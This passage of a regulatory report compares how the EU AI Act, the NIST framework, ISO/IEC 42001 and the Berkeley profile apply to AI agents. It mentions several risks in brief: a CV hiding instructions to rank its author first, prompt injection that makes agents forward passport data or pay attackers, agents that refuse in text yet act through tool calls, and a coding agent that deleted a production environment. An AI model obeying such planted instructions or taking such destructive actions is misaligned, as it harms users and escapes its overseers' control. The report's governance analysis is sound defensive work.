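Article 6 sets out two routes into the high-risk category. The first covers AI systems that are themselves products under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or that serve as safety components of such products, if the product needs a third-party assessment. The second covers the uses in Annex III, which fall into eight areas:

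- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, including credit scoring
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system with an Annex III use is not high-risk if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk. Its provider must record why the system is exempt before marketing it and register it in an EU database. The 2026 amendments also narrowed the first route, for safety components, by excluding software that serves only convenience, efficiency or automation unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

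Classification depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents, which is awkward for an agent that can do almost any office task. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote those uses. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to block such uses technically as well, or to design for the most demanding duties they can foresee.

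According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines also treat connected agents as high-risk when their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. An employer's supplier could not avoid the high-risk category by having one agent collect applications, another score them and a third write the rejections. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company.

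It can also be unclear how many systems such a group contains. In an example from Nannini and colleagues, a coordinating agent with three specialist agents could count as one system or four, depending on whether the provider also markets the specialists separately. This number determines how many conformity assessments the provider needs.

### What high-risk duties would mean for an agent

The recruitment agent screens applications, ranks candidates and schedules interviews, so it falls under the employment heading of Annex III. Its provider will have to meet requirements on risk management, data, logging, accuracy and security, among others. The Act states these requirements in general terms, and Nannini and colleagues work out what they would mean for agents.

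Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, throughout the system's life. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the provider must specify which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and when the agent must refer a case to a person. For example, a hiring agent might be allowed to send interview invitations alone but need approval to reject a candidate.

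Article 10 covers the quality of training and test data and the detection of bias. An agent complicates this duty because it produces new data as it works. For example, if recruiters' feedback influences later rankings, the provider has to decide when the agent's operating records become training data.

Article 12 requires automatic logging. For an agent, the log should show which tools it called, what data it retrieved and what happened as a result, so that an investigator can reconstruct a decision. Providers cannot record everything, because the logs will contain applicants' personal data and data protection law requires companies to keep such data to a minimum.

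Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including resilience against outsiders who try to alter how the system behaves. A CV containing hidden instructions to rank its author first would be such an attempt. Nannini and colleagues argue that providers must enforce an agent's limits outside the model, through access controls rather than written instructions. They cite a survey by Kim and colleagues, which found that current defences address individual weaknesses but do not stop an attack from spreading from one tool to the next. These defences also do not stop an agent from doing harm with permissions it legitimately holds, as in the procurement fraud that the Five Eyes agencies describe.

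The provider must also run a quality management system, monitor the agent after sale and report serious incidents. Article 14 requires human oversight, though critics doubt that people can supervise fast-acting agents effectively.

The employer that uses the agent has fewer duties than the provider. Under Article 26 it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. It must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. Public bodies and some private companies, such as those that use AI for credit scoring, must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

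### When a deployer becomes a provider

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system without building one. Under Article 25, this happens when the company puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that connected a general office agent to its applicant database and told it to rank candidates could therefore take on all of a provider's duties.

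The European Union revised this article in 2026. The original provider is no longer the provider of the altered system, but it must give the new provider technical documentation, information about known weaknesses and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

Article 25 also partly covers the companies that supply an agent's tools. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or service that the system integrates. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Authorities can now fine companies that break these rules on cooperation and agreements. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt. The requirement is hard to apply to an agent that finds new tools while running,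 since a provider cannot sign an agreement with a supplier it does not know about.

### Transparency

Article 50 applies whether or not an agent is high-risk. If a system interacts with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system is used to recognize their emotions or sort them by biometric traits. The Commission recently published a code of practice that explains how to meet these rules.

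An agent may have more people to inform than a chatbot does, because it can contact many others on its user's behalf. If the rebooking agent emails a hotel to change an arrival date, the receptionist may not realize that a machine wrote the message. Nannini and colleagues argue that the duty to inform extends to everyone whose rights or interests the agent's actions affect, including a person whose account it changes. Their argument is convincing for the receptionist, who exchanges messages with the system. It is weaker for someone like the gym member who lost a place on a waiting list, because Article 50 concerns people who interact with an AI system and that member never did.

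### General-purpose models

The provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. An agent developer that uses another company's model should obtain the provider's documentation for developers and take the model's known limitations into account. The developer's risk assessment needs to cover more than these limitations, because the provider may not have foreseen how the agent would use the model.

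Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data would therefore just exceed the threshold:

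6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This figure stays the same when a developer connects the model to a bank account or a company's servers. The Act partly makes up for this by letting the European Commission designate other models as having systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The Commission says a model's level of autonomy and tool use can be decisive. Designation is the Act's most direct way of taking an agent's abilities into account, but it places duties on the model's developer rather than on the company that chooses the agent's tools and permissions.

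Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them against attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the models from theft and tampering. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes a voluntary way to meet the duties on general-purpose models. Under its safety and security chapter, providers should consider, among other things, a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents. Providers can rely on the code to help show compliance, but unlike following a harmonized standard, following the code does not create a legal presumption of conformity.

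Under non-binding Commission guidelines, an agent developer that retrains a model also becomes a model provider if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, that would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than most agent developers would need. Adding tools, memory or instructions involves no training, so a developer can greatly expand the range of actions an agent can take without getting closer to the limit.

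### Dates and enforcement

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties for Annex III systems, and a general question-and-answer page by the European Commission still gives that date. The European Union's amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced it. The timetable is now as follows:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans in Article 5; AI literacy |
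| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50; most enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
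| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

Many older systems will stay exempt for longer. A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could benefit from this rule. But agent developers often replace the underlying model or add tools, and they will have to judge whether each change is significant enough to end the exemption.

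The 2026 amendments also divided supervision between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office has sole authority over an AI system when the same company or corporate group develops both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and some uses in finance, law enforcement and the courts. National authorities supervise most other systems, as well as deployers outside the provider's group. For example, the AI Office would supervise an AI laboratory's own recruitment agent, while a national authority would supervise a rival agent from a software firm that licenses the laboratory's model.

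The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to give it access to an AI system and impose fines. It can also publish decisions against companies and make their promises of improvement legally binding. Its technical expertise will be important for agents, because inspectors have to examine an agent's tools, permissions and logs as well as its model.

### Nine kinds of agent and the laws that apply

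The AI Act is only one of the EU laws that can apply to an agent. Nannini and colleagues identify several others:

- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an agent processes personal data, and so to nearly every agent.
- The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications, such as the emails an assistant reads.
- The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and other intermediaries, including their use of agents to moderate content.
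- The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and hardware that connect to a device or network.
- The NIS2 Directive requires operators in critical sectors to manage cyber risks, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) does the same for finance.
- The Data Act gives users rights over data from connected products, such as smart meters.
- The revised Product Liability Directive, which takes effect in late 2026, covers damage from defective software.

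The compliance map sorts agents into nine categories by what they do. Nearly all share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools, but their legal positions differ widely:

| Agent | Position under the AI Act | Other laws likely to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Transparency duties; high-risk if it contributes to certain credit or insurance decisions | GDPR; Digital Services Act if on a platform |
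| Recruitment | High-risk | GDPR, including its rules on automated decisions |
| Coding | Transparency duties | Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into connected products |
| Finance and accounting | High-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness | GDPR; investment rules if it gives investment advice |
| Sales and marketing | Transparency duties | GDPR, ePrivacy Directive, Digital Services Act |
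| Research | Transparency duties | Copyright law; Data Act if it uses data from connected products |
| IT operations | High-risk if it serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure | NIS2 Directive, Cyber Resilience Act |
| Healthcare | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Medical device law, GDPR |
| Personal assistant | Transparency duties | GDPR, ePrivacy Directive |

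The map dates from April 2026, before the final amendments, but those amendments did not change the uses listed in Annex III. The map is a guide to likely duties rather than a ruling on any product. To apply it, a provider lists every tool its agent can call and asks whether each one handles personal data, interacts with a connected product, publishes on a platform or operates in a regulated sector. The combined answers show which laws to check. The provider has to keep the list current, since one new tool can make another law apply.

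The rebooking agent is a personal assistant on this map, so the AI Act mainly requires disclosure that it is an AI system. Data protection law demands more, because the agent handles passport and payment details. In February 2026, the Spanish data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents, which Nannini and colleagues summarize. The organization that decides why and how an agent processes personal data remains responsible for that processing, however independently the agent works. It should separate the agent's memory by user and purpose, limit how long it keeps the data and be able to erase the data on request. The Dutch authority warned the same month that organizations remain fully accountable for agents with broad access to their systems.

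The Spanish guidance includes a "rule of 2", which draws on work by Meta and the programmer Simon Willison. An agent without human oversight should have at most two of these three features: untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the power to take actions that affect people. The rebooking agent has all three, since it reads outside web pages, holds passport details and spends money. Its payment checkpoint provides some of the oversight the rule calls for, but a fake notice could still make the agent forward the passport details unless forwarding them also required approval.

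A single incident can also require reports under several laws. If attackers used a hospital's agent to steal patient records, the hospital might have to send an early warning under the NIS2 Directive within 24 hours and notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours. That law would cover an agent offered as a downloadable program but may not cover the same agent if it runs purely as a web service.

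Even together, these laws leave a gap for agents that are neither high-risk nor part of a physical product. Providers may have to secure these agents against attackers, but no general rule requires them to show before sale that the agents are safe in normal use. Nannini and colleagues think the EU's general product safety rules probably do not cover standalone software.

### Alleged gaps in the Act

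Critics say the Act fits agents badly even where it clearly applies. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), Kathrin Gardhouse and Amin Oueslati of the AI governance think tank The Future Society identify problems in five areas: performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight.

On performance, they argue that the Act's accuracy requirement presupposes a correct answer. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and no single result is correct. This is a problem for open-ended tasks, including some in high-risk areas such as public benefits. It matters less when someone can check the result, such as whether the rebooking agent found a morning flight within the price limit.

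Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Act requires only model providers to address misuse, while agent providers have general cybersecurity duties. They add that the Act names attacks such as data poisoning but not prompt injection. This criticism goes too far for high-risk agents, because Article 9 requires their providers to assess foreseeable misuse and Article 15 is broad enough to cover an outsider who changes an agent's behaviour through hidden instructions. The criticism is stronger for other agents, whose providers have neither duty under the Act.

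The privacy argument is that the Act's data rules are designed for a fixed dataset that a provider can check before sale, whereas an agent keeps collecting information and may carry it from one context to another. The GDPR fills part of this gap because it applies for as long as an agent processes personal data, and the Spanish guidance on memory addresses this problem directly. But providers still lack an agreed method for applying the AI Act's data requirements to an agent in use.

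On equity, Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that the assessment of effects on fundamental rights does not cover many private employers, and that it is periodic, although an agent's decisions may change with use. The provider of a recruitment agent will still have to check its data for bias, so applicants do not depend on that assessment alone. The 2026 amendments also allow providers and deployers of any AI system to process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, but do not require anyone to look for it.

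Their criticism of oversight is that agents may act too fast for a person to intervene, and that some actions cannot be undone.

### What standards and guidance could fix

Harmonized standards could settle many of these questions without a change in the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them for the Commission, with separate documents on risk management, logging and oversight, cybersecurity, data and other topics. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to explain how to oversee autonomous agents, manage the data they collect continuously, and measure accuracy and robustness in open-ended tasks.

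The drafts already address agents to some extent. According to Nannini and colleagues, the risk management draft treats a system's autonomy as a risk factor, and the cybersecurity draft is meant to cover access controls for systems that use tools. But most of the drafts were still confidential when Nannini and colleagues wrote, so they inferred much of their account from the Act's requirements rather than from agreed text.

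They also identify three problems that the drafts do not cover: agents that delegate to other agents, memory that gradually changes an agent's behaviour, and agents that connect to tools outside their original list. If the final standards leave these out, a provider could follow every standard and still have no presumption of conformity for some of its agent's most distinctive risks. It would have to devise its own tests and persuade the authorities they were adequate. Nannini and colleagues quote an earlier report in which The Future Society concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

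The Cyber Resilience Act shows why standards writers may hesitate to cover agents. The group drafting its standard for web browsers left out browsers with AI agents because it thought the technology was too new and practice too unsettled to standardize. The general security standards for that law do not address prompt injection either. These gaps also affect the AI Act, because a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them.

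Guidance from the AI Office could come sooner, and it is most urgent for models with systemic risk, whose providers already have duties. Gardhouse and Oueslati want it to explain how far model providers must foresee the agents that other companies will build, and what would count as adequate protection against loss of control. They also ask who should deal with harm that arises only when agents interact. The Code of Practice recognizes this risk but does not explain how to reduce it or whether model providers are responsible for it. The Commission is separately preparing guidelines on the duties of companies along the AI supply chain, and these could clarify the position of tool suppliers.

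Neither standards nor guidance can extend the high-risk duties to new uses. Gardhouse and Oueslati cite a December 2025 incident in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment, causing a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. According to Nannini and colleagues' mapping, a coding agent is subject only to transparency duties under the AI Act. The procurement agent in the Five Eyes scenario would probably also fall outside the high-risk category, because Annex III does not list approving payments to suppliers.

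The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it without a new law, but only within the eight areas already listed. These do not include general purchasing or coding. Extending the high-risk duties to agents that do this work, or to every agent that can spend money or delete data, would therefore probably need new legislation.

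## NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001: general risk management applied to agents

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their purpose. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 deal mainly with how the organization behind a system assigns responsibility for AI, finds and ranks risks, and responds when something goes wrong.

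The argument for this approach is that a good process still works when the technology changes. A company that lists its AI systems, gives each one an owner, tests them and reviews the results can do the same for any new kind of system. NIST designed its framework to address new risks as they emerge, and considers this flexibility most important where the effects of AI are hard to foresee.

Many agent failures are also organizational failures. In the Five Eyes agencies' procurement scenario, the company reviewed the agent's permissions only once. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, a configuration error left the test environment connected to the internet. Regular reviews of permissions and network settings could have caught both mistakes, whatever model the agent ran on.

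NIST acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself give an organization the right culture or incentives. In 2023 it also deferred evaluating whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

### A refund agent and the four functions

The core of the NIST framework is a list of 72 outcomes grouped under four functions. Under Govern, an organization sets organization-wide policies and responsibilities. Under Map, it establishes what a system is for and whom it could harm. It tests and monitors the risks under Measure, and decides what to do about them under Manage. The organization can choose which outcomes to pursue, and should return to the functions as the system and its uses change.

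Suppose an online shop wants an agent that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays refunds.

**Govern.** The shop adds the agent to an inventory of its AI systems, which helps prevent agent sprawl. Its executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. They also decide how much risk to accept, because NIST sets no limit. The shop defines the roles of the staff who oversee the agent, trains them, and plans what to do if the outside model or payment service fails. It also needs a procedure for retiring the agent safely.

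**Map.** The shop records the agent's purpose, the people it affects and the limits of its knowledge, such as the fact that it cannot inspect a returned parcel. It examines the risks of every component, including components from other companies, and defines how people will oversee the agent. The shop then estimates how likely and serious each possible harm is, and makes a first decision on whether to go ahead.

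NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and overpays 1% of them by an average of 30 euros, for an expected monthly loss of 3,000 euros. If there is also a 2% chance each month that an attacker hijacks the agent and extracts 200,000 euros, the expected monthly loss from an attack is 4,000 euros. The attack is then the larger risk, even though it would happen in only one month out of 50 on average.

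**Measure.** The shop tests the agent in conditions like those it will face, including forged receipts and messages with hidden instructions. NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI to evaluate. For the refund agent, they would mean roughly the following:

- Validity and reliability: it pays the right refunds, and does so consistently.
- Safety: it does not endanger people, property or the environment.
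- Security and resilience: it withstands attacks and recovers from disruption.
- Transparency and accountability: people can find out what it did and who is responsible.
- Explainability and interpretability: staff can tell how and why it reached a decision.
- Privacy: it protects customers' personal data.
- Fairness: it does not treat some groups of customers worse because of bias.

A fairness test, for example, could compare how often the agent refuses equally valid claims from different groups of customers. People who did not build the agent should take part in the assessment. After launch, the shop keeps monitoring the agent and gives customers a way to report problems and appeal. The shop should also record any risks it cannot measure.

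Under the **Manage** function, the shop can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each risk. It might accept small overpayments and insure against large ones. It could also cap the agent's refunds at 5,000 euros a day. If staff would notice an attack within a day, the cap would reduce the expected loss from 4,000 euros a month to 100. The shop documents the residual risk (what remains after safeguards), makes sure somebody has the means and authority to switch the agent off, and tells affected customers about errors.

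### The Generative AI Profile

The Generative AI Profile is the usual name for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which applies the four functions to AI that produces text, images and other content. Several of its twelve risks bear directly on agents:

- Confabulation, NIST's term for hallucination, could lead the refund agent to invent a returns policy.
- Human-AI configuration covers problems in how people work with AI. One is automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system too much, which could lead staff to approve refunds without reading the claims.
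- Information security includes the larger target that generative AI offers to attackers.
- Value chain and component integration covers parts from outside suppliers that the organization cannot trace or has not properly checked.

The profile mostly describes AI whose output a person reads. For example, it explains that confabulation can cause harm when users believe false content and act on it. A refund agent can cause harm without anyone believing the false content, because the agent itself can issue a refund based on it.

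NIST's suggested actions mainly address governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents. The agency covered only risks with empirical evidence at the time and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That was a reasonable rule in July 2024, but most of the detailed evidence on agents, including the large prompt injection competition and the test agents that entered real systems, is more recent. NIST said it would add risks and actions as evidence accumulated.

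### The unfinished revision

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST says it is revising the framework, but version 1.0 remains current.

The requested deletions would make little difference to agents because none of the affected passages deals with what an AI system is allowed to do. Version 1.0 has a category on workforce diversity and an outcome on environmental impact, and the Generative AI Profile discusses misinformation.

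The framework's name may also change. On 29 September 2026, an executive order directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though existing legal definitions stay the same for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*. NIST updated its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the next day. The page has a new title but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

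### ISO/IEC 42001 as a management system

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the management system an organization uses to direct its work with AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an edition identical to the international text, applies to organizations of any size or type that provide or use AI-based products or services. The standard has the same structure as ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, so a company that follows either can extend its existing procedures.

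The requirements follow a plan-do-check-act cycle. In the planning stage, the shop decides which activities the system covers, adopts an AI policy, assesses risks and chooses controls. It then runs the refund agent under those controls. To check the results, it monitors performance, carries out internal audits and has senior managers review the findings. Finally, it corrects failures and their causes.

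Planning includes a risk assessment, which covers what could keep the organization from meeting its objectives, and an impact assessment, which covers the effects on individuals, groups and society. The risk assessment should identify the money the shop would lose if the agent paid fraudulent claims. The impact assessment is meant to identify harm to customers even when the shop may save money, such as when the agent wrongly refuses honest customers who write poor English.

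Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The organization records which controls it applies, and justifies leaving out the others, in a document called the Statement of Applicability. A company that buys its model might, for example, exclude a control on acquiring training data.

Other ISO/IEC standards give more detail. ISO/IEC 23894 covers AI risk management, ISO/IEC 42005 covers impact assessment, and ISO/IEC 5338 covers the AI system life cycle. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

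### What an auditor checks

An organization can follow ISO/IEC 42001 without seeking certification. Either way, according to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on*, it should expect to keep an AI policy, a statement of the system's scope, risk and impact assessments, the Statement of Applicability, records of staff competence and event logs.

A certification auditor examines records like these for evidence that people follow the procedures. At the shop, the auditor might select one complaint and trace how staff handled it. If the shop's own rules require a weekly review of large refunds and nobody did one in March, the auditor should report a failure to conform.

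The auditor does not have to test the agent against hidden instructions or decide whether a cap of 5,000 euros a day is low enough. A shop that tolerates a lot of risk could therefore have a well-run management system and a poorly protected agent. The certificate may also cover only part of the organization, so a customer who relies on it should check that it covers the agent. Audits are yearly, so the shop could replace the agent's model or add tools months before an auditor reviewed how it handled the change.

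ISO/IEC 42001 became available as a European standard in 2026, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue entry *Information technology*. This does not make it a harmonized standard under the AI Act, so a certificate still creates no presumption of conformity with the Act.

### Whether the documents mention agents

The word "agent" does not appear in NIST's framework. The opening clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 do not discuss agents either, but they adopt the vocabulary of ISO/IEC 22989, which defines an AI agent as an automated entity that responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. That definition is broad enough to include much simpler software than today's agents.

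Agents fall within the scope of both documents, even though neither uses the word. NIST's definition of an AI system includes systems that make decisions affecting real or virtual environments, with varying levels of autonomy. The framework also mentions risks from interactions between AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for special consideration of automated decision-making and of systems that keep learning and so change their behaviour during use.

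The omission matters more for which risks an organization thinks to look for. The common security concerns listed in the framework are adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model), data poisoning, and the theft of models or data. The list does not include hidden instructions that make a system misuse its own permissions. A shop that worked only from this list could protect the model carefully and still overlook what the agent might do with the payment system.

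NIST's advice on priorities also fits some agents badly. NIST suggests that systems may deserve lower priority at first if they interact only with other computer systems and their training data is not sensitive. An agent that maintains servers may never deal with the public, yet it could delete a company's live data. NIST adds that such systems can still have wider effects and need regular assessment, but a busy company might not get around to assessing its low-priority systems.

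Some organizations may fill these gaps themselves, but Russo and Choi found few reports of risk assessments that cover the whole agentic system.

### The missing operational detail

A broader criticism is that the documents tell organizations what to achieve but not how to build it into software. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) compared 24 sources, including NIST and ISO documents and research on testing and controlling agents. It found that the official documents explain what organizations should govern, monitor and improve, but do not directly explain where software should check an approval threshold, how it should block an unsafe tool call, or what evidence an investigator would need to reconstruct a disputed action. Dhiman likewise concludes that the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act address agents only partially.

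The refund agent shows how much remains open after the shop has met an outcome on NIST's list:

| Outcome in the NIST framework | What the shop still has to decide |
|---|---|
| It has defined how people oversee the agent | Which refunds need approval, and which part of the software enforces this |
| It monitors the agent in use | Which tool calls to log, and how quickly an alert must reach someone |
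| It can deactivate the agent | Whether switching the agent off also cancels queued refunds and revokes its credentials |

For the first row, the shop could write in the agent's instructions that refunds above 100 euros need approval, or it could make the payment system reject any that haven't been approved. Either might formally satisfy the outcome, but only the payment system would still block unapproved refunds after a successful prompt injection.

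Koch and Wellbrock review research that suggests such choices have large effects. One study found that an agent may refuse a harmful request in text and still carry it out through tool calls. In another, checking each step before the agent took it reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average.

Koch and Wellbrock do not want every requirement turned into an automatic check. They propose four questions for deciding where a requirement belongs:

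1. Observability: can the software see the relevant event before or as it happens?
2. Decidability: is the rule clear enough to automate?
3. Timeliness: can the software step in early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
4. Attestability: can someone later reconstruct from the records whether the agent followed the rule?

If the answer to each of the first three is yes, the rule is a candidate for runtime enforcement, in which software checks an action against policy before the agent carries it out. If any of the three fails but the records are good enough, an audit is the better place for the rule. In logical notation, with *O*, *D*, *T* and *A* standing for a yes to each question:

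- Runtime enforcement: *O* ∧ *D* ∧ *T*
- Later audit: *A* ∧ ¬(*O* ∧ *D* ∧ *T*)

The shop's 100-euro limit passes the first three questions, since the payment system can read the amount and stop the payment. A rule against treating groups of customers unequally does not, because unfairness may only show up across thousands of refunds. The shop can check for unfairness afterwards if it keeps suitable records. Rules that depend on contested values need human judgement, for example to decide whether to make an exception for a bereaved customer who missed the deadline.

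The study reviews selected documents and includes no new experiments. It shows that the general frameworks lack the detail, but not how often companies that follow them fail to supply it.

### Profiles and control catalogues

Defenders of the general frameworks can reply that this detail was left out on purpose. NIST aimed to provide a catalogue of outcomes rather than "one-size-fits-all requirements", and ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to be combined with other standards and an organization's own experience. An approval limit of 100 euros might suit a shop but would be unworkable for a bank's corporate payments. On this view, the detail belongs in profiles and control catalogues (lists of specific safeguards), which their authors can tailor to a sector and update without rewriting the framework.

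NIST is now preparing some of this material, including AI overlays for Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology or use. NIST researcher Martin Stanley explained in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Explains What’s Next for Federal AI Standards* that the AI overlays build on existing security controls. NIST also consulted on a cybersecurity profile for AI until 30 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and has begun separate work on standards for agents.

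Banking has more specific guidance. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework that covers human approval and supervision, testing, monitoring and outside suppliers, and gives an example of how to sort agents into risk tiers. Examiners can use it to ask a bank about a particular agent, not just whether the bank has an AI policy.

The reply defends the design convincingly, but the detailed layer is still incomplete. In a 2026 keynote for the American National Standards Institute, Schlenoff presented a timeline noting that no consensus standards yet existed for agents. The refund shop is neither a bank nor critical infrastructure, so it would have to assemble its controls from general security catalogues and unofficial documents such as the Berkeley researchers' profile for agents. Even with a complete catalogue, an engineer applying a least-privilege control, for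 example, would still have to work out which orders and payments this particular agent needs to reach.

NIST's framework offers a method for that work. An organization can write a current profile of how it manages AI risk and a target profile of how it wants to, then plan how to close the gaps. The shop's target could specify that the payment system rejects any refund above 100 euros without a person's approval. But the shop would have to know enough about agents to include that requirement.

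## The Berkeley profile and other proposals from researchers

Researchers were writing rules for agents before standards bodies took up the subject. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys a plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The model developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept the agent from spending money, and the airline could have insisted that a person confirm the sale. Because each could blame the others, the paper calls for agreed baseline practices for every party.

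"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" proposes seven practices. Someone should test whether the agent suits the task, limit its actions and require approval for the important ones, and give it cautious default behaviour. The user should be able to see the agent's reasoning and actions, a second AI system should monitor both, and outsiders should be able to trace the agent's actions to a person. Someone must always be able to turn the agent off. The paper lists unanswered questions for each practice. It offers no method for stopping attackers from hijacking an agent, though it notes that this is likely to be a significant challenge.

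### Why agents got their own profile

Researchers at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, first wrote a profile for the kind of model that most agents run on, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). Five of them then wrote the *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* with Charlotte Yuan, and the center released it in February 2026.

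They wrote a second document because most AI risk frameworks concentrate on the model. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), a detailed account on a marketing news site, they consider that approach largely applicable to agents but possibly insufficient. An agent's risks also depend on its tools, its surroundings and the other agents it works with. Suppose a company tests a language model thoroughly and then builds it into an agent that maintains 200 servers. The tests may show that the model rarely gives bad advice about servers, but the company would also need to know what happens if the agent follows its own bad advice on all 200 in one night.

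Separate rules for agents could leave a company that already follows NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 with two sets of controls for one system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, therefore recommends extending the existing frameworks to cover whole sequences of actions, decisions that involve several parties, and authority that changes over time. The Berkeley profile takes this approach, keeping NIST's four functions and numbered outcomes and adding advice on agents to them. Like NIST's framework, it is voluntary.

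### Six levels of autonomy

The profile sorts agents into six levels. At L0 a person controls the system directly, and at L5 the agent is fully autonomous and the user only observes. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) had proposed a similar five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, with the user as an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. They regard autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a company can run a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy.

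Safeguards should increase with an agent's level. For L4 and L5 agents, the profile recommends emergency shutdown, comprehensive activity logs and permissions based on the agent's role. Buyers should ask suppliers to disclose an agent's level and should write safeguards for agents into their contracts.

Autonomy level alone is a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do, because the damage also depends on what actions the agent can take. The Berkeley profile partly corrects for this by recommending real-time failure detection, especially for agents that have wide powers and take high-stakes, irreversible actions.

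### Risks the profile adds

Many of the profile's risk categories, such as privacy, misinformation and misuse, also appear in NIST's Generative AI Profile. It adds risks that arise when the system acts, such as cascading failures. The detailed logs that make agents accountable can also be used for surveillance. People with access to better agents may gain an advantage over those without, creating a new form of inequality.

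The profile also warns that an agent's abilities can be more dangerous together than separately. An agent that reads email can leak information, and one that makes payments can pay the wrong person. If an agent does both, anyone who can email it may be able to get it to send them the company's money.

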